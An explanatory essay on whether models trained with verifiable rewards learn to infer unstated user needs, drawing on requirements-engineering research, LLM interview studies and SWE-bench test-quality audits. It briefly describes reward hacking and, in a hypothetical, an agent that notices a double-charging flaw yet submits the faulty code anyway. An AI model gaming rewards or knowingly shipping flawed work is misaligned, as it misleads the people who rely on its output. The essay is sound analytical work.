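# Can models trained on verifiable rewards learn what stakeholders actually mean?

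## What verifiable rewards are and what it means to infer intent

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks that a computer program can grade. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, the program checks the result, and training makes answers that pass more likely. AI developers have relied on it heavily since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 of 2025. The people who use the resulting models rarely supply a grading program with their request. They write a sentence or two and leave out details that seem too obvious to mention or that they do not know themselves. Whether training on automatically graded tasks teaches a model to infer what these people need is an empirical question.

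### From predicting text to earning rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the latest model series from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. Nobody labels this text with what its writers wanted, but a corpus this large presumably includes a great many bug reports, complaints and code reviews, and a model that predicts those well has probably picked up something about what makes customers angry.

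A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably carry out requests. Developers therefore usually train it to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then use reinforcement learning. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning does not require someone to supply a good answer. It only needs a way to score the model's own answers, so what the model learns depends heavily on how they are scored.

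### Scores from a program and scores from people

In RLVR, a program or some other fixed check computes the score. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer from the response and compare it with 77. The response earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the model's code on known inputs. If the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the model gets its reward if fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists games, which can be scored by who wins, and formal proofs, which software such as Lean can verify line by line.

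Lambert's team, which coined the term RLVR, first planned to call these rewards "ground truth" rewards. They dropped the phrase because an answer can be checkable without being the only right one, since many different programs pass the same tests. Those programs may differ in ways the tests don't check. The Fibonacci solution in Lambert's example passes all three tests, but it recursively recomputes the two previous numbers at every step, so computing fib(50) takes some 40 billion function calls. Whether that matters depends on what somebody wanted the function for, and the reward contains no information about that.

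Reinforcement learning was first used in language-model training to align models with human intent, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). That older method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the reward model gives each answer a score r. The method assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The reward model can then score new answers without human input. This works for requests such as "explain opportunity cost", where a good answer is clear, complete and helpful, qualities that no program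 could look up.

Developers generally prefer to score with a program when they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a program returns the same score every time, instantly and almost for free, whereas a reward model is an approximation that the model being trained can exploit. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* goes further and counts the absence of reward-model error as the main advantage of RLVR, leaving only one way to fail, which is for solutions to pass the check without being correct. That exception is very large for the study of intent, because a test suite can run without a fault and still check too little. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares Lambert's title, is more cautious. It concludes that verifiable rewards usually capture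 a narrow notion of quality and should complement RLHF, which remains necessary where the right answer depends on taste or context.

But reward models, like programs, can fail to judge whether an answer meets a need that has several parts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, found instruction-following and agentic prompts unsuitable for its RLHF stage because the reward model could not reliably determine whether an answer met a complex set of constraints.

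The line between the two has also become less sharp. Developers have extended rewards from exact answers to checklists and task-specific rubrics, as *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. DeepSeek keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it writes rubrics and has the model itself judge the answers against them. The verifier is whatever issues the score, whether that is a test suite, a proof checker, a rubric or a judging model. A rubric can include needs that no user would think to state, if its author thinks of them.

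### Why no released model is a pure test

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, comes about as close to pure RLVR as any well-known model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts how the model's developers trained it from a pretrained model using rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. They avoided a neural reward model because they had found that one might lead to reward hacking at scale. For R1 proper, they added a reward for consistent language, which slightly lowered performance but made the output more readable, a human need that rewarding correct answers alone had not met. Mellum 2 was also trained with RLVR and without RLHF, though it started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can unambiguously check the response to every training prompt.

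Most developers combine verifiable rewards with other kinds of training. According to Lambert, models called reasoning models because of their RLVR training still use large amounts of RLHF. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Where and What to Reward* that production pipelines often combine the two, while controlled studies usually examine them one at a time. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models for its V4 series and then has a single model learn from all of them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) describes pretraining followed by substantial further training towards the values in a document it calls a constitution, and mentions crowd workers who choose between answers. Anthropic uses that document at several stages of training, and its *Claude's new constitution* adds that Claude itself uses it to produce synthetic training data. OpenAI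 discloses less about its flagship. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but gives no breakdown of the rewards.

Even full disclosure of a model's training would not show how much of its performance came from verifiable rewards. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained small coding models in several ways and tested them on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. A model trained only to imitate good examples scored 23.7, and adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 35.7. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage scored 1.0, because the starting model did too poorly at such tasks to benefit. Since reinforcement learning added twelve points after imitation but almost nothing without it, there is no sensible way to say what share of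 the 35.7 came from the rewards.

### What a coding agent does with a request

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software project, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the result. In the example used throughout, the checkout of an online shop keeps timing out, and the owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request comes from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark built around similar cases.

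The model receives the instruction as text and responds with an action, such as a command to list the project's files. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and returns the output, also as text, and the model chooses its next action based on everything so far. Liu and colleagues allow the agent eight actions: list files, read a file, write a new one, edit one in place, replay a recorded run of the project, run a script in a sandbox (an environment closed off from the outside), ask the user a question, or submit the work. On the checkout task, an agent might open the payment code, find the call that times out, write the module, run the project to confirm that the checkout goes through, and submit the change. It might also read the payment logs, which the instruction does not mention.

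Training for this work can follow the same loop. The agent attempts a task in a sandbox, a program runs tests on the project as the agent left it, and the result becomes the reward for the whole chain of actions. DeepSeek built a platform for training and testing its agents, and one cluster of it manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at a time.

### Stated, inferred and true requirements

The shop's logs show that payments that timed out had usually gone through. The customer's card was charged, and only the response was lost. A module that just sends the payment again will therefore charge many of these customers twice. The owner asked only for a checkout that completes, but also needs it to charge each order exactly once, for example by looking up whether an order is already paid before trying again.

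The stated requirements are what the instruction contains, here a retry after a timeout. The true requirements are everything the result must satisfy to serve its stakeholders, written down or not. A stakeholder is anyone whose needs the result must meet, which takes in the customers, although they never wrote to the agent. The inferred requirements are the agent's working estimate of the true ones. Liu and colleagues make this exact by treating each true requirement as a yes-or-no function r of the finished project x, with the value 1 if the project satisfies it and 0 if not. The outcome is the product

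U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x),

which equals 1 only when every requirement holds. Let r₁ stand for "a checkout that timed out gets completed" and r₂ for "each order is charged once". The plain retry module scores 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that follows instructions literally never lets its estimate depart from the stated requirements, and on this task it can only fail until the owner comes back with complaints from customers.

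Suppose the training tests for such a task simulate a timeout and check only that the next attempt succeeds. The module that charges twice passes and receives the full reward. If the tests also count the charges, it receives nothing. RLVR can use either set of tests, so whoever writes them determines whether the model is rewarded for charging twice.

The owner never said that customers must not pay twice, but would agree instantly. This is tacit knowledge, which people rely on without stating. But the owner hasn't read the logs, and so doesn't know that a retry would make customers pay twice. Liu and colleagues point out that much earlier research assumes users already know all their requirements and only have to be asked for them. Here, if asked "What should happen after a timeout?", the owner would probably answer "Try again". A useful question would have to include the evidence, for example,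 "These orders are already paid, so should the module check before it charges?"

At least one developer, Anthropic, has written down an aim of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that the company's models should attend to a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and "background desiderata", implicit standards that the user might not mention even if asked to spell out those goals. For example, a programmer probably does not want the code switched to another programming language. In the shop, the retry module is the immediate desire, orders that go through are the final goal, and charging once is a background desideratum. The document also says that models should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and that a model that notices other bugs while fixing one should point them out without necessarily fixing them. An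 agent that rewrote the whole payment system on its own initiative would also have misread the owner.

### Three questions in one

To ask whether RLVR teaches a model to infer intent is to ask three things at once, and the answers can differ.

The model may be able to work out the unstated need from the logs, or from general knowledge that repeated payment requests are risky. A model that ships the faulty module might still answer well if asked directly what could go wrong with retries.

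An agent that has worked out what the owner means may still not act on it. It could build the once-only charge into the module, ask the owner, or go ahead and flag its assumption when it submits the work. It could also note the duplicate charges in its reasoning and submit the plain retry anyway. To the owner, that failure looks the same as missing the problem altogether, but a developer would have to fix the two differently, because the model needs an incentive to use its knowledge in the first case and needs to acquire that knowledge in the second.

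*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's presentation of that model, reports that the model can run ambiguous engineering work for days. This is some evidence, from the developer's own testing, that a current model copes with incomplete instructions. It doesn't show whether that ability comes from RLVR, which rewards passing tests, or from crowd workers' choices, synthetic data written using a constitution, or angry customers' complaints in the pretraining text. To find out, one would have to give the RLVR stage to only one of two copies of the same model, then compare their work on the same checkout.

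## Why written requirements leave out what people need

The shop owner asked for a retry after a timeout and did not mention that customers must not pay twice. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that studies how developers find out and record what a system has to do, has examined such omissions for decades, mostly with a human analyst in the role a coding agent now has.

### How a correct specification fails

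Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the logic in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". In Zave's own summary, requirements are entirely a matter of the environment, the part of the real world in which the software will operate. For the shop, that means customers, cards, bank accounts and the company that processes the payments. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, collects the paper's definitions. A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. Domain knowledge K describes the environment as it is regardless of the software. A specification S states what the program must do, in terms that programmers can implement directly. The three belong together as

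S, K ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from S and K taken together. S is not enough by itself, because a program only receives and sends messages, whereas R is about money leaving somebody's account.

In the shop, let R be the requirement that each order leads to exactly one charge. Let S be the specification that the module resends a payment request if no response arrives in time, and stops at the first confirmation. Let K be the owner's belief that a payment that times out has not gone through. If K is true and a confirmation eventually comes, R follows from S because the attempts that timed out charged nothing, the confirmed attempt charged the card once, and the module makes no further attempts.

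The logs show that the owner's belief is false, so the first step of the derivation is wrong, and one timeout followed by one success usually results in two charges. The programmer has implemented S correctly, and every test of S will pass. If the owner had no opinion about what happens to a timed-out payment, K would lack that statement. Anyone who wrote out the derivation would then get stuck at the first step and have to ask, but few people write one out for a retry module.

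We can repair the argument by changing S so that the module first checks whether the order is already paid, but then we must also add to K the assumption that the payment company's records are up to date. If a charge takes ten seconds to appear in those records and the module retries after five, the customer still pays twice.

Burkin's (2023) overview of the field, *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, divides K into two parts. Domain properties hold regardless of what is built, while assumptions depend on a device or person behaving as expected. Software that keeps a train's doors shut whenever the measured speed is above zero protects passengers only if the speed sensor works. A wrong assumption of this kind contributed to a fatal accident in 1993, when Lufthansa Flight 2904 overran a wet runway, killing two people and injuring 56. Kang and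 Shaw (2024) explain in *tl;dr* that the condition for activating reverse thrust relied on the wheels turning above a certain speed once the plane was on the ground, but the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. They also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code, and the rest to usability problems and a poor understanding of requirements.

Slides from MIT therefore separate two checks. The first is whether the assumptions and the specification together imply the requirement, and the second is whether the finished program meets the specification. A test suite written from the specification, including one used to compute a verifiable reward, performs only the second check, so it misses the duplicate charges, which come from a failure of the first.

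### What people know and do not say

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Requirements engineers use the term tacit knowledge more broadly, for anything relevant that a customer knows and an analyst does not learn. The usual framework, from Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues, classifies each relevant fact by whether the customer knows it and whether the analyst is aware of it. Tacit knowledge is an "unknown known", which the customer has and the analyst doesn't suspect exists. *Unknown Knowns* (2011), a one-page paper, lists several reasons why people don't share such knowledge. They may hope to gain from their silence, not realize that the knowledge matters, fail to find the words, or be unaware that they have it. What will draw the knowledge out depends largely on which reason applies.

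A question, even a poor one, usually brings out a need that somebody could state but hasn't. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, describe an art historian who wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. The analyst asked whether the photographs of the paintings were in .jpg or .tiff format, and learned that no digital archive existed. The historian had known this but had not thought it relevant. A prototype would presumably have revealed it too, as soon as somebody tried to load the pictures. If a customer is deliberately withholding information, a question is less likely to help, and the analyst may have to watch the work or read the records.

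Experts often cannot put into words how they do their job, so asking them is not always enough. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, accompanied inspectors who examine ships for safety certificates. Within minutes of boarding, one inspector decided to check all the lights certified for explosive environments, and then found numerous other faults. When asked why, the inspector mentioned experience, clues picked up while boarding, and a gut feeling. By following several inspectors, the researchers identified typical clues, such as the freshness of the paint, the tidiness of the deck and signs of stress in the crew. Observation didn't turn the inspector's judgment into a rule, but it showed the researchers what the software must not interfere with.

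A prototype can also help with such needs, because people can reject a product whose faults they couldn't have described in advance. Kang and Shaw write that it is well known among requirements engineers that stakeholders struggle to say what they want from software before using it.

Zappavigna (2007) argues in a doctoral thesis that Polanyi underestimated language, and that people express tacit knowledge through their grammar without noticing. The thesis pilots an interview method in which the interviewer asks about particular grammatical features of a person's answers. If Zappavigna is right, an interviewer who listens more closely can uncover some of the needs that seem to require observation.

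Some needs go unnoticed by everyone, and these are called unknown unknowns in Gervasi's framework. One of Ferrari's customers wanted a smart elevator. The customer and the analyst discussed its functions and safety at length, but neither thought of the certification it would need. Asking the same customer more questions would probably not have helped, but consulting a regulation or another stakeholder could have. Sometimes a question reveals such a need by luck. A swimmer wanted a device that would count strokes per lap, and the analyst, trying to picture how it would work, asked how it could measure the length of a lap. The swimmer realized only then that the device had to detect a change of direction.

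The duplicate charges are of this kind until someone reads the logs. Neither interviewing the owner nor watching the owner work would reveal them. Testing a prototype would not reveal them either if the developer used a simulated payment service in which a timeout always means that no money has moved. Real use would reveal them, at the customers' expense. But the logs already contain the evidence, and a coding agent can read them in seconds, which gives it an advantage over an analyst who can only talk to the owner.

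### How a misunderstanding can reveal a need

Ferrari and colleagues arranged 34 interviews with 18 people, who played customers with ideas for new software. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and statistics, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari was the analyst in every interview, and the team studied the 232 remarks that Ferrari found ambiguous. A remark counts as ambiguous if the analyst interprets it differently from the customer or cannot interpret it at all.

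In the authors' model, an analyst has to find an interpretation of a remark and then accept it. Acceptance depends on whether the interpretation fits what the analyst has understood so far about the system's purpose, the other requirements, the customer's field and the likely design. If either step fails, the authors call the result an unclarity. In the interviews with experts, 30% of the ambiguities were remarks that the analyst couldn't interpret, often because of an unfamiliar term. Another 21% conflicted with the analyst's understanding of the customer's field.

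One customer wanted to know how long until the next bus, and also where the bus was. The analyst understood the words but saw no point in showing the position. The customer wanted it to tell whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, and would switch to another means of transport if it was stuck. This was the actual goal of the system, and the customer had not mentioned it.

Other remarks have more than one acceptable reading, which the paper calls multiple understanding. A customer asked for a dashboard showing what was going on in "specific areas", which could have meant regions or topics. Such cases made up 24% of the ambiguities with software engineers. The analyst can also settle on a single wrong reading, and will ask about it only if it seems odd. A mother wanted a baby swing whose movement could change, which the analyst took to mean its frequency. The mistake became clear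 only when she later described sequences of movements in different directions. The paper also defines correct disambiguation, in which a listener unconsciously chooses the right reading, but no cases could be observed because nothing interrupts the conversation.

Errors that the analyst did not notice at first made up 7% of the ambiguities in interviews with experts and 1% of those in interviews with engineers. These figures include only errors that surfaced before the interview ended, so the real share may be considerably higher.

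The authors then judged whether each ambiguity had helped uncover something. It had in 96% of cases with experts and 91% with engineers. With experts, the discovery was mostly tacit knowledge about their field (61%), and with engineers it was mostly a tacit requirement (59%). In 12% of cases with experts and 16% with engineers, it was something neither side had known before.

Ferrari and colleagues do not regard the interviews as a rigorous empirical study. The percentages are weak evidence because the same people invented the categories, applied them and judged what each ambiguity had revealed, and one of them was the interviewer. The bus example is more persuasive because it shows how an ambiguity can uncover an unstated goal. The analyst asked about the request because it made no sense, and the answer contained a goal that the customer would not otherwise have mentioned. A coding agent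 that finds a plausible reading for every instruction does not have that reason to ask.

### Surveys and field studies

The best-known surveys of requirements problems are called *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*. Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) report in *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* that the first survey covered 58 companies in Germany and the second covered 228 companies in ten countries, with one person answering for each company. Burkin reports that the most frequent complaints in the larger survey were incomplete or hidden requirements, poor communication between the team and the customer, and requirements that kept changing. Respondents often linked these problems to project failure.

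This is good evidence that practitioners regard missing requirements as a major problem, but much weaker evidence of how often requirements are missing. One employee can hardly know every project in a company, and no team can report a need that it never discovered. The category of incomplete or hidden requirements also combines needs that a customer never mentioned with documents that somebody didn't finish.

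Some older and more famous numbers deserve even less trust. The Standish Group's 1994 CHAOS report, a survey of 365 IT executives, classed 31.1% of projects as canceled and reported that canceled and troubled projects together cost an average of 189% of the original estimate. According to Burkin, later researchers found this overrun much higher than in other studies of the period and thought the survey had probably attracted too many problem projects. An analysis of 171 projects found, in most cases, no significant increase in the time needed to resolve issues later, although textbooks often repeat that correcting a requirements error after delivery costs 100 times as much as correcting it early.

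Palomares and colleagues gathered more detail from fewer people, interviewing 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies about one finished project each. The practitioners had an average of 16 years of industry experience. Ten reported that stakeholders had trouble understanding or articulating their needs and priorities, and twelve reported that needs had changed. One project involved moving an existing system to a new platform. Nobody knew how the old system worked, and the customer could not say exactly what should be different until tests of the new system went wrong.

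Only one of the 24 described tacit knowledge as such. The stakeholders in that project took some features for granted and never mentioned them, and those features were missing at the end. The authors note that none of the studies they compare with their own had identified tacit knowledge as a challenge.

Tacit knowledge may cause trouble more often than practitioners report. The "hidden requirements" in the larger surveys are probably in part tacit knowledge under another name. A developer who learns of a need late in a project may also record it as a change, even if the stakeholder had it from the start. The practitioners in the Swedish study had few opportunities to discover what users could not tell them. Twenty relied on group methods, mainly meetings and workshops, none reported observing users at work, and only two had involved actual end users.

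The report by Sporsem and colleagues suggests what such a process can miss. DNV, which inspects and certifies ships, was replacing the software used by its roughly 1,000 inspectors, called surveyors. The developers had begun with a three-day workshop for 50 surveyors and tested the software with the same people every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people, including three surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours accompanying seven surveyors at work.

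They saw that the surveyors often had to wait, for instance while the crew measured the gas in a tank, and wanted to use these breaks to record faults. The application required so many taps that they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. DNV had also added a chat function to preserve the advice that surveyors gave each other. The surveyors used it for simple questions but discussed difficult ones by phone, so the system never recorded the most valuable conversations. The developers also didn't know that surveyors and captains gathered around the drawings and checklists, on screen or on paper, to negotiate the day's work.

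In interviews, the surveyors had simplified their work and left out much of this. The developers suspected this and had repeatedly asked to visit a ship. But not every gap required a visit. The old checklists had marked new items in red, and the new system did not. The surveyors knew exactly what they had lost, so the developers could probably have found out by asking them directly about the old checklists.

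DNV helped fund the research, which covers one company. The researchers learned more from watching surveyors than from interviewing them, but they also spent far more time watching. They did not measure whether the software improved as a result. Still, they give specific examples of needs that a large workshop and repeated user tests had missed, and surveyors and managers broadly confirmed the findings when the researchers presented them.

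### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take a lot of skilled people's time, so researchers have tried giving part of the work to language models. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) first had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the next question at 20 moments sampled from interviews about finding apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. One group of crowd workers rated the model's questions, and another rated the questions the human interviewers had asked. GPT-4o's questions averaged 0.2 points higher on each of the six-point scales for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but the differences were not statistically significant.

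In a further experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions meant to avoid a particular interviewing mistake, such as using jargon or failing to bring out tacit knowledge. Raters thought the model avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs (68%). But one analyst wrote all the human questions, and nobody put any of the questions to a stakeholder, so the ratings only measure how promising the questions looked to people outside the interview. The analyst also judged that 21 of 30 questions from the original interviews failed to bring out tacit knowledge, even though all the interviewers had been trained. If that judgment is sound, a model can match trained interviewers and still miss a lot of tacit knowledge.

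In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o conducted whole interviews. In 33 sessions, students played either the owner of a hair and nail salon who needed appointment software or the operator of three ski resorts who needed a booking system. The researchers had derived 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resorts from the role descriptions. With a three-sentence prompt, the model fully elicited 60.9% of these requirements and partly elicited another 12.8%, for a total of 73.7%. A longer prompt with detailed interviewing guidelines did not significantly change the total, although two of the salon's requirements never came up in any interview that used it.

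Korn and colleagues compared the model with human interviewers only on the mistakes they made. The model did about as well as trained students, whose mistakes had been rated in 18 earlier interviews. The researchers had no figures for how many requirements a human would have found, so it is impossible to say whether 73.7% is a good score. It may also be somewhat too low, because they looked for the requirements only in the summary of each interview.

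More importantly, the students had just read what their character needed and could state it, yet the model still missed about a quarter of those needs. The study could not show whether the model would have discovered something that the salon owner took for granted or had never noticed. With the short prompt, about 15% of the model's questions introduced an idea that the students hadn't mentioned, such as appointment reminders or a loyalty program. A suggestion like this may reveal a need that the owner hadn't thought of, but it may also lead the owner to accept a feature that nobody needs, and the authors noticed that the model's suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. The model also ended the interview when a student seemed bored or short of time, sometimes without asking who else might have useful information.

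The GPT-4o version in both studies dates from August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so RLVR probably contributed little to its skill at interviewing. Current models are several generations newer and might well find more. Korn and colleagues tried to train a better interviewer by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an even older model, on up to 50 transcripts of student interviews. The fine-tuned model was incoherent and sometimes strayed from the interview's purpose. They mainly blame the uneven quality of the transcripts, and the version trained on only the ten best did better than those trained on all of them.

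In the most recent of these trials, a human stayed in charge. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, used the newer gpt-5-mini to write questions in advance, track the topics covered and suggest follow-up questions on request. They compared 21 interviewers who had this help but no training in elicitation with 22 trained interviewers who worked without the help. All of them interviewed people about apps those people regularly used.

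The interviewers with AI help asked about twice as many follow-up questions, 33.7 on average against 16.3, but covered fewer topics, 9.6 against 14.5. The authors had another model extract each user's goals from the transcripts and arrange them from general to specific. Interviews with AI help yielded more goals, 47.5 on average against 38.6, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger share of these goals were specific. These interviews were also much longer and produced fewer goals per turn of conversation, 0.98 against 1.27. The two groups differed in both training and AI help, so the study cannot separate the effects of training from those of AI help, as the authors acknowledge. The suggested follow-ups do not seem to explain much of the difference, because interviewers used only 28 of 140 word for word and fewer than half of the interviewers rated the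 feature useful.

Singhal and colleagues counted goals without knowing what the users needed, so a longer list is not necessarily more complete. The way they prepared the questions may even have narrowed the search. Before each interview, the interviewer rated how familiar the possible topics were, and the model wrote questions only about the seven or eight most familiar ones. This keeps the conversation fluent, but a need that everyone has overlooked is more likely to fall under one of the omitted topics.

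## How a requirement becomes a test or a formal statement

A developer can use a written requirement for RLVR only after turning it into tests or a statement in a formal language such as Lean. Training takes far more tasks than developers could write by hand, so they often convert work that other people did for other reasons.

### From a merged change to a reward

On GitHub, a website that hosts code, programmers propose changes to public projects as pull requests. A pull request often answers an issue, a message that reports a bug or asks for a feature. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, explains how it turns merged pull requests into training tasks. To apply this to the payment example, suppose the shop's code is public, the owner posted the request for a retry as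 an issue, and a programmer resolved it last year.

The pipeline separates the programmer's change into the fix, which is the retry module, and the tests that came with it. It restores the project to its state before the change and builds a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. It then tries the script on both versions of the project. The tests must fail on the old version and pass on the version with the programmer's fix. If they don't, an agent repairs the script and tries again. Once the script works, the model in training receives the issue and the old project and has to write its own fix, and the script's result becomes the reward.

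This confirms that the tests can distinguish the old project from the fixed one but, as the team acknowledges, does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction. For example, a test that simulates a timeout and expects the order to go through will fail on the old checkout, which never retries, and pass on the new one. That test qualifies even if the programmer's module charges customers twice.

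The tests also can't include a need that the original programmer failed to meet, however obvious it is from the logs, because the original fix must pass them. If the programmer overlooked the duplicate charges, a test that counted charges would fail on the programmer's own module, and the pipeline would treat the script as broken.

A false pass is a wrong solution that passes the tests, such as a module that charges twice when the tests check only whether the order goes through. A false failure is a correct solution that fails the tests. If the programmer also wrote a test that requires the payment company to receive a second request after every timeout, a better module that looks up the order, finds it already paid and sends nothing would fail. Training on that test would reward the double charge and withhold the reward from the module that does what the owner needs.

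### Checking the instruction and the tests

The Qwen Team notes that the purpose of a change may depend on offline discussions, a project's conventions or the maintainers' expectations, and that the issue may contain little of this. The team therefore uses a language model to check whether each task's instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The model can browse the project, run commands and read the tests. The team's examples of faulty tasks include issues of only a few words and issues that refer to private Slack conversations. Some tests check a function unrelated to the issue, and others require the output to reproduce a spelling mistake.

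The team compared the judge with human annotators using precision (the share of labelled tasks that deserved the label) and recall (the share of deserving tasks that received it). Across five versions of the judge, a score combining the two ranged from 91 to 95 out of 100 for clear instructions, but only from 75 to 81 for matching tests. Matching tests are harder to identify because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover. The version that did this best also saw worked examples and the original fix. Its precision was 76%, so about a quarter of the tasks it approved as having matching tests did not have them.

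The Qwen Team then trained a model by reinforcement learning with and without the filter. Training on the filtered tasks led to better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more often faulty, so a developer who takes a low success rate as a sign of difficulty will keep many broken tasks. However, all three benchmarks score models by running tests, so the gains show that the model got better at passing tests, not necessarily at serving users.

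The payment task would probably pass this filter even though its tests don't count charges. "Retry after a timeout" is a clear instruction, and a test for a completed order matches it. If the tests also counted charges, the judge might well reject the task, because the issue never mentions charges. The judge could keep the task if it found the evidence in the logs, but its job is to check whether the tests match the instruction. A strict filter of this kind removes unfair tasks, and also some tasks that would reward a model for working out an unstated need.

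### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Researchers built SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, in much the same way in 2023. It takes resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects and gives the agent the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail before the original fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and check that things that already worked still do. The shop's old checkout never charged an order twice by itself, so if someone had already written a test that counted charges after a lost response, it could catch the faulty module even if nobody had thought about retries.

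OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers examined 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. They flagged 38.3% for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons and kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The percentages are on the high side because three people rated each task and the most severe rating counted. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict.

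One discarded task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and their test required a warning whose exact wording they settled on in a later discussion. An agent that made the setting work would have failed, and so would an agent that phased it out with a differently worded warning. Phasing out the setting was a real preference of the maintainers, which an agent might conceivably have guessed, but it could not have guessed the exact wording of the warning.

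Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used annotators' comments on 112 badly underspecified issues to identify what information was missing. Guidance on how to implement the change was missing in 37% of them, an outside reference in 15%, and steps to reproduce the problem in 12%. The paper's table gives 65% for error details and 33% for a description of the correct behavior, but the two figures are swapped in its text. The authors then had GPT-5 rewrite issues from SWE-bench Verified with some of the information removed. On 700 rewritten issues, the success rate of an agent based on an open model, Seed OSS 36B, fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Not all of the drop comes from requirements that the agent could no longer infer, because an error message also helps a programmer find the faulty line.

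By early 2026, OpenAI had concluded that even the cleaned benchmark was no longer useful for leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

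In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked functionality that the task description left out. In one task, the original change fixed three problems with a function in the mathematics library SymPy, but the description covered only one of them, so models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

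OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, where one would expect tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept wrong work are more likely to be found among tasks that models pass, which the audit did not cover. Its figures therefore concern false failures and cannot be used to estimate how often a solution like the double-charging module passes.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. The issues and their fixes are public, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. On one Django task, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from around Django 4.1. In a study of inferred requirements, a model that supplies an unstated requirement may therefore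 have worked out what the user needed, or may have already seen the answer.

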